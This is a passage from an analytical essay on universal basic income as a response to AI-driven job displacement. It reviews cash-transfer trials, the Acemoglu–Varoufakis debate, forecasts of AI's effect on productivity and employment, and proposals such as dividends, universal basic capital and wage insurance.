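Another worry is that a basic income would lead people to quit their jobs. Several trials have measured this. In one of the largest in the United States, which Sam Altman helped fund, two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that the money led people to work somewhat less. In their January 2026 revision, labor market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and recipients worked one to two hours a week less. Not counting the payments, their incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. They used the extra time mainly for leisure. Their well-being improved in the first year but then fell back to the control group's level.

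These averages hide large differences. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, with no significant change among the other recipients. Sherman (2025), of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, notes that people in their twenties spent more time on education, which offset most of their reduction in work.

The German basic income pilot found less effect on work and more on well-being. From 2021, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years, paid for by around 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The control group had 1,580 people. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on whether people had a job and only a small, statistically insignificant shift toward part-time work. Recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved considerably.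 Kasy, who worked on the study, reports with Lehner that much of the gain lasted after the payments ended. But the results use data from only 107 recipients, as WU Vienna's *Empirical Research* (2025) notes. A fall in employment as large as the American one would have meant only four or five fewer recipients working, so the pilot could easily have missed it.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviews 30 randomized American trials. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all the trials, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. The larger trials deserve more weight because small samples give erratic results, and half of the 30 trials had no more than 151 recipients. Payments like these therefore most likely reduce work modestly.

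A permanent UBI for a whole country could have quite different effects from a trial. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to hold on to a career, but might give it up if the payments were for life. A trial also reaches too few people to change wages, prices or attitudes to work. Outside funders pay for it, so nobody's taxes go up. In the three-person economy, a trial would measure how people respond to the 12,000 but not to the 30 percent tax. Corinth and Mayhew add that results from the years around the pandemic may not carry over to an economy that AI has transformed.

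Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and this dividend is closer to a permanent, universal payment. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found it had no effect on how much people work and another that found a moderate reduction. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, a small fraction of what most UBI plans would pay.

None of this evidence settles Acemoglu's point about purpose. Most of the Germans who felt better on a basic income also had jobs. The trials cannot show how people would feel if they received the money because AI had taken their work.

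### Is basic income defeatist?

In the debate with Varoufakis, Acemoglu called UBI "defeatist." He argued that there was little evidence that jobs were disappearing en masse, and that the real problem was a shortage of good jobs, with decent wages, security and a sense of purpose. In his view, a UBI does nothing about that shortage, and it suggests that a small, highly educated minority will produce most of the wealth while everyone else lives on a share of it. *Power and Progress* says more harshly that UBI "fully buys into the vision of the business and tech elite."

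Varoufakis accepted part of this. He said he would oppose a UBI that replaced the existing safety net, meant giving up the struggle for good jobs, or relied on ordinary taxes. He proposed a "universal basic dividend" instead. Companies would have to deposit perhaps 10 percent of their shares in a public fund, and the dividends would go to every resident. He argues that the public already helps create the companies' capital by paying for research through taxes and by supplying data whenever people search the web or write a review. The central bank would add newly created money, in amounts that depend on the state of the economy.

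This answers the complaint about a two-tiered society better than an ordinary UBI does, since people would receive the money as owners. But the shares would not yield much at first. If a country's companies are worth $60 trillion and pay out 2 percent of their value each year, a tenth of the shares brings in $120 billion, or about $460 a year for each of 260 million adults. Most of a larger payment would have to come from the central bank, and Acemoglu had written in 2019 that newly printed money could not finance a permanent UBI. The dividend would become more useful if AI greatly increased profits. Acemoglu replied that a good case for taxing profits or wealth does not justify spending the revenue on a universal payment.

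Varoufakis's other argument is that an income floor strengthens workers' bargaining power because it lets them refuse bad jobs. Kasy and Lehner explain this in terms of outside options, meaning what a worker has if she quits. She would lose her wage and any EITC, but she would keep a UBI. She could then more easily demand better pay or resist abuse, and an employer who wanted to keep her would have to offer more. Howard makes the same comparison and argues that the EITC helps employers keep wages low. Acemoglu wants a higher minimum wage alongside the tax credit partly for this reason.

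Acemoglu answered that there was no evidence of a UBI raising wages, and the later trials have not supplied any. Vivalt and colleagues looked closely at job quality and found no improvement, and their results rule out average wage gains of more than 58 cents an hour. In Germany, the payments hardly changed how large a pay cut people said they would accept before quitting. These are weak tests, because an employer has no reason to raise pay across the board when only a few workers have a temporary income. AI poses a more serious problem for the theory, because refusing a bad offer only helps if the employer needs a person to do the work. If a machine can do it too, a worker who uses her UBI to hold out for higher pay gives her employer another reason to buy the machine. An income floor would therefore do more for workers if technology also kept them hard to replace.

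The word "defeatist" fits people who propose a UBI because they think mass unemployment is inevitable, but not Varoufakis or Howard, who want a UBI alongside other reforms. Howard would combine it with higher minimum wages and laws that make it easier to organize unions. He also points out that Acemoglu overlooks people who care for relatives without pay, who already contribute a great deal and need economic security more than a job. Acemoglu's remaining argument is that campaigning for a UBI would distract from creating good jobs. That is possible, but he gives no evidence that support for one reduces support for the other.

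### Whether redistribution would last

Acemoglu's political objection, raised in *Redesigning AI*, was to ask how democracy could function if most people no longer had meaningful work and, if it could not, how anyone would enact redistribution or keep it in place. The history in *Power and Progress* suggests why jobs might matter politically. Industrial workers found it easier to organize and demand a share of the gains once they gathered in factories and cities. People who receive payments at home have no workplace to organize and no labor to withhold.

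Advocates of a UBI reply that programs last when everyone benefits from them. Howard contrasts Social Security and Medicare, which are nearly universal and very popular in the United States, with targeted "welfare," which is not. Acemoglu doubts that $1,000 a month would turn billionaires into supporters of redistribution, but a UBI would not need their support, since two of the three people in the three-person economy gain from it. However, the popularity of Howard's examples may depend on their link to employment, which a UBI would not have. Americans generally qualify for Social Security and Medicare through years of work and payroll taxes, either their own or a spouse's, and many feel that they have earned the benefits.

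Alaska's dividend has no such link, and the state has paid it every year since 1982. Although the dividend is popular, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half when oil revenue collapsed, and politicians have fought over its size ever since. The dividend was easier to start than a national UBI would be, because oil revenue funded it and no taxpayers had to give up part of their earnings.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks the problem is more familiar than it sounds. Most Americans do not have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, caring for others or out of work, and the welfare state already supports many of them. He thinks more productive technology makes this support easier to afford. That is a good answer to the claim that societies cannot support a majority without jobs, but it is less reassuring about politics. Most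 of today's non-workers have worked, expect to work or live with someone who does, so they share interests with employed voters in a way that people permanently displaced by AI might not.

Steering AI would also take political power, and the 2025 tax law went in the opposite direction. If technology companies had enough influence to cut a UBI, they could probably also block a tax on automation. Acemoglu could answer that successful steering helps to sustain itself, because people with good jobs can still organize and strike. But workers only get that advantage after the policy has succeeded. Until then, steering depends on the same legislature as a UBI, and voters would notice a smaller monthly payment much sooner than a change in how companies deduct software.

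## Whether redistribution could cope if AI replaced much of human work

Acemoglu's case against a UBI depends partly on how much work AI takes over. In his 2019 column, he said he would prefer a UBI to mass impoverishment if those were the only choices, and he granted that a UBI would create "a broad sense of ownership." But he saw no evidence that work would disappear any time soon. AI has improved greatly since then, and his forecast of how much work it will take over has stayed low.

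### What Acemoglu expects from AI

In June 2026 Acemoglu expected firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Over ten years this would raise productivity by about 0.55 percent in total, and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. He gets from tasks to productivity with Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in different parts of an economy add up:

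Productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average fall in their cost

If the affected tasks make up 5 percent of the economy, a productivity gain of 0.55 percent means AI makes them about 11 percent cheaper on average. The result depends heavily on the share of tasks affected and how much cheaper they become. If AI took over 20 percent of tasks and made them 30 percent cheaper, the same formula would give a gain of 6 percent. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

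Acemoglu keeps his inputs low because he thinks most studies test AI on easy, well-defined tasks that are not typical of the economy. He told Lichtenberg that current models do badly at much real work and that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI."

AI has improved quickly on tests of real work, which counts against him. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Because the test uses whole projects, the score is hard to dismiss as success on the easy parts of a job. Still, a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends in a product that someone can judge, and many jobs have neither.

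### From capability to job loss

The index measures capability, or what AI can do when given work, rather than adoption, or how much work firms give it. Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it ..." About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Even that share overstates adoption, because a firm counts as a user if it gives AI only a few tasks.

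AI adoption can be much faster in some occupations than in others. On Jon Stewart's podcast in April 2026, Autor compared long-haul truck drivers with call center workers (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). The United States has about 3.5 million of each. Even if a perfect self-driving truck went on sale tomorrow, companies would take decades to replace their fleets, and many drivers would retire in the meantime. A call center only has to change its software.

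Job losses depend on how firms respond to AI as well as on how widely they adopt it. If AI lets one accountant do the work of two, her firm may dismiss a colleague, or it may cut its prices and take on more clients. So far the effects on employment have been small. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in Semafor in April 2026 that overall unemployment was 4.3 percent. He cited research by Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI but slower hiring of young workers.

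These figures are reassuring about the present, but they are of little use for predicting the next few years. Anthropic's economists have modeled a mild future and an extreme one, which differ almost entirely after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), they think it could become clear in the next year or two which future is unfolding, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

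### Planning for the failure of steering

In his 2021 essay *Redesigning AI*, Acemoglu called it "a fantasy" to build shared prosperity predominantly on redistribution. Daniel Susskind, an economist at Oxford and King's College London, objected in Boston Review that Acemoglu was attacking an extreme case. Redistribution would have to be the main source of prosperity only if most people had no work, which Acemoglu did not expect. Susskind asked about a more likely world in which 15 or 20 percent of people have no work.

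Redistribution on that scale would be expensive but plausible. If wages make up 60 percent of national income and the people who lose their jobs had earned a fifth of all wages, replacing their pay in full would take 12 percent of national income, and replacing half would take 6 percent. Social Security and Medicare together already cost about 9 percent of American GDP.

Susskind also used Acemoglu's climate analogy to argue against him. Countries cut emissions, which is mitigation, but they also adapt to the warming they fail to prevent. Steering AI is comparable only to mitigation. Acemoglu admitted that redirecting technology would be difficult even in the best circumstances, so Susskind thought he should also plan for the attempt falling short.

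The criticism is fair to the essay but less fair to Acemoglu's views as a whole, since he had already proposed better unemployment benefits and a targeted guaranteed income. But if AI displaced another fifth of the workforce, those workers would join the people who are already poor, and the guaranteed income program would have to become much larger.

Susskind suspects Acemoglu resists adaptation because he thinks only jobs can give most people a purpose. Susskind notes that 53 percent of American workers say they are not engaged in their work and another 13 percent say they are actively disengaged, while 15 million people in the United Kingdom volunteer. If work and purpose are inseparable, Susskind thinks the state may have to provide jobs. If they are separable, it could support people while they do useful things without pay. The engagement figures are weak evidence for the second option,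 since someone who is bored at work can still be worse off without it. The refugees in Bangladesh valued even a simple part-time job for more than its pay.

In Brookings' *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Acemoglu and Susskind largely agreed about the near future. Susskind expected there to be enough jobs, but thought some people would lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or refuse work that did not fit their idea of themselves. He thought there might not be enough demand for human work later in the century. Acemoglu thought the outcome was still open and that AI would do "whatever we choose it to do."

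Two years later, on Stewart's podcast, Acemoglu was less sure how much time there was to choose. He still expected change to come more slowly than AI companies predict, but he could not in good conscience rule out mass displacement within five years. He worried that many sectors could be hit at once. When power looms cut weavers' earnings by about two thirds, the weavers could at least go into factories. If every white-collar occupation shrinks together, it is much less clear where people would go.

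Economists usually argue that people will still have work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at everything, its capacity is limited, so it is most productive to use it where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Bourne relies on this argument. Acemoglu thinks it would fail with AGI, because AI that could do everything very cheaply would have no shortage of capacity. Autor disagreed with him about the result, saying that many problems are political or personal and that even a brilliant AGI plan for reorganizing MIT would not make the reorganization happen.

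### A richer economy with the same total pay

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions would mean for the United States by 2030. It presents three scenarios and assigns no probabilities to them. Korinek, who developed the theory of steering with Stiglitz, now works at Anthropic, which published the paper and has a stake in the subject.

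| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
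| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is therefore close to the paper's mildest scenario for 2030. The model covers only AI's effects on cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of American workers. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

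In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while output rises by a third, so total labor income hardly changes. Nearly all of the additional output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The effects on workers differ greatly by occupation. Cognitive occupations have 21.5 percent fewer jobs than in mid-2026, and pay in them is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations is 33.6 percent higher because people with those skills have become relatively scarce.

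This near-perfect balance in labor income depends on how easily the economy can add capital. When machines and data centers are hard to add, their owners can charge more and workers get less of the gain. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital expands faster than past saving would suggest, because investors around the world finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. Their results imply that labor income in the extreme scenario would be about a sixth lower than without AI if the supply of capital were much less flexible, and about a sixth higher if it were perfectly flexible.

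The scenarios also take as given how much AI replaces people and how many new tasks it creates, which are the two things Acemoglu most wants to change. In the extreme scenario, about 27 percent of people's work moves to machines. If AI were just as capable and widely used, but replaced workers only half the time and created one new task for every two it automated, the net loss of work would be about 7.5 percent. The productivity gain in this model would be roughly the same, because AI lowers the cost of a task equally whether it does the task or helps a worker do it. That assumption favors steering, because if replacing the worker saves more, a government that steers AI away from automation gives up some output.

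### Whether the winners could pay

Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore total pay in the cognitive occupations and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no transfer on this scale has ever been made in response to technological change. When Chinese imports destroyed American manufacturing jobs, the gains from trade mostly did not reach the workers who lost out.

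Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more hopeful. He told NPR that very fast growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today." Such growth would create the resources, but the government would not automatically be able to spend them. In the extreme scenario, most of the new income goes to capital, which the United States taxes much less than labor, so Congress would probably have to change the tax code first.

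The economist Alex Tabarrok also thinks compensation is affordable. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he extended the scenarios to ten years and found that labor as a whole would need a transfer only in the modest scenario. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that mediocre automation is worse for workers than brilliant automation. Tabarrok also gives three reasons why even the 9 percent figure overstates how hard adjustment would be.

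Tabarrok begins with people who enter and leave the workforce. An accountant who retires does not need to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing from the start. He concedes that this does little by 2030, when the extreme scenario already has 17.9 percent of cognitive workers unemployed.

He would also shift taxes from wages to consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, then for each dollar shifted they would save a dollar in wage taxes and pay 45 cents more in consumption taxes, a gain of 55 cents. A shift worth 5 percent of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75 percent of GDP. But much of this gain would go to electricians and others whose pay has already risen, and none of the wage tax cut would go to people who have lost their jobs.

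Finally, Tabarrok points to times when governments found large sums quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. But the benefits were an emergency measure and the British payment was a single settlement, while displaced workers might need 9 percent every year. The British case also gives less reason for optimism because the money went to the owners, who had political influence, and not to the people they had enslaved.

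Compensating workers is much harder if the automation is only so-so. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is only as productive and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks, and the supply of capital is tight. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating the cognitive occupations takes 84 percent of the gain. If each dollar they received cost everyone else $1.19, because of administration and weaker incentives to work and invest, compensation would use up the entire gain. Redistribution is therefore most affordable when AI is extremely productive and least affordable in the case Acemoglu has long warned about, which is also where steering would help most.

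### High incomes and shared ownership

Compensating displaced professionals is different from giving everyone an income floor. An office manager who used to earn $100,000 and now receives $12,000 a year has some security but has lost most of her income. Many 2026 proposals focus on the income floor.

In April 2026 Elon Musk called for a "universal high income", paid by federal checks, as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He predicted that it would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the output of goods faster than the money supply grew. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the philosopher and UBI advocate Karl Widerquist replied that this is a generous UBI under another name. He agreed that growth makes a high payment more affordable. He and Jack Rossbach estimate that a UBI large enough to end official poverty would now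 cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. But he called Musk's view of inflation wishful thinking and said richer people would probably have to pay more tax. He also thinks Musk is focused on the wrong problem, because automation has so far brought low pay and insecurity more than unemployment.

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was then running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would start only when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. In Semafor, he described it as an insurance policy funded by a tax on AI use and by government stakes in the leading AI companies. Bores would also reduce tax write-offs for AI investment that leads to less work, so his plan combines redistribution with steering. The thresholds partly address Bourne's complaint that it is too early to create a huge new benefit for a crisis nobody has seen. But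 if they were poorly chosen, a recession could trigger the payments by mistake, or a slow loss of entry-level jobs might not trigger them at all.

Sam Altman's shift from fixed cash payments toward ownership would matter a great deal in the extreme scenario, because shareholders would receive part of the rise in capital income, while a fixed payment would stay the same. But the paper's figures imply that a public fund owning a tenth of the country's capital would earn about 3.4 percent of GDP a year after depreciation, far less than the 9 percent needed for compensation.

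On Stewart's podcast, Autor made the case for "universal basic capital", in which the government would give every child shares at birth that they could not spend until they turned 18. Autor considers it risky that most people's income depends entirely on the value of their own labor. Shares would protect them if income moved from workers to owners. They would also carry voting rights, which people might keep even after selling the shares. The plan would do little for someone who loses her job in 2028, since it starts with newborns. For people like her, Autor suggested wage insurance, which helps only if they can find another job. A worker who went from a $25-an-hour job to one paying $15 would receive half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $8,000.

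Acemoglu told Autor that shared ownership would be "a nice addition to a functioning labor market." But he objected to any scheme, including one based on dividends, that pays people so that they can simply not work. He said such a scheme would harm their mental health, threaten social peace, and create the two-tier society he had warned about in his debate with Varoufakis. Autor cited Norway, where the public owns a huge fund built on oil revenue and people are "doing okay," but Acemoglu replied that Norwegians also work.

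Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds as long as most people have jobs. Even in the extreme scenario, about 88 percent of the labor force would be employed in 2030, so dividends would mostly add to wages, as they could in Norway. If AI and robots later replaced most other work too, dividends would have to support people who had no wages. The voting rights on their shares might give these people some of the bargaining power that workers now get from the ability to strike. But they would need enough shares to outvote the founders and other big investors, who would have strong reasons to oppose the transfer.
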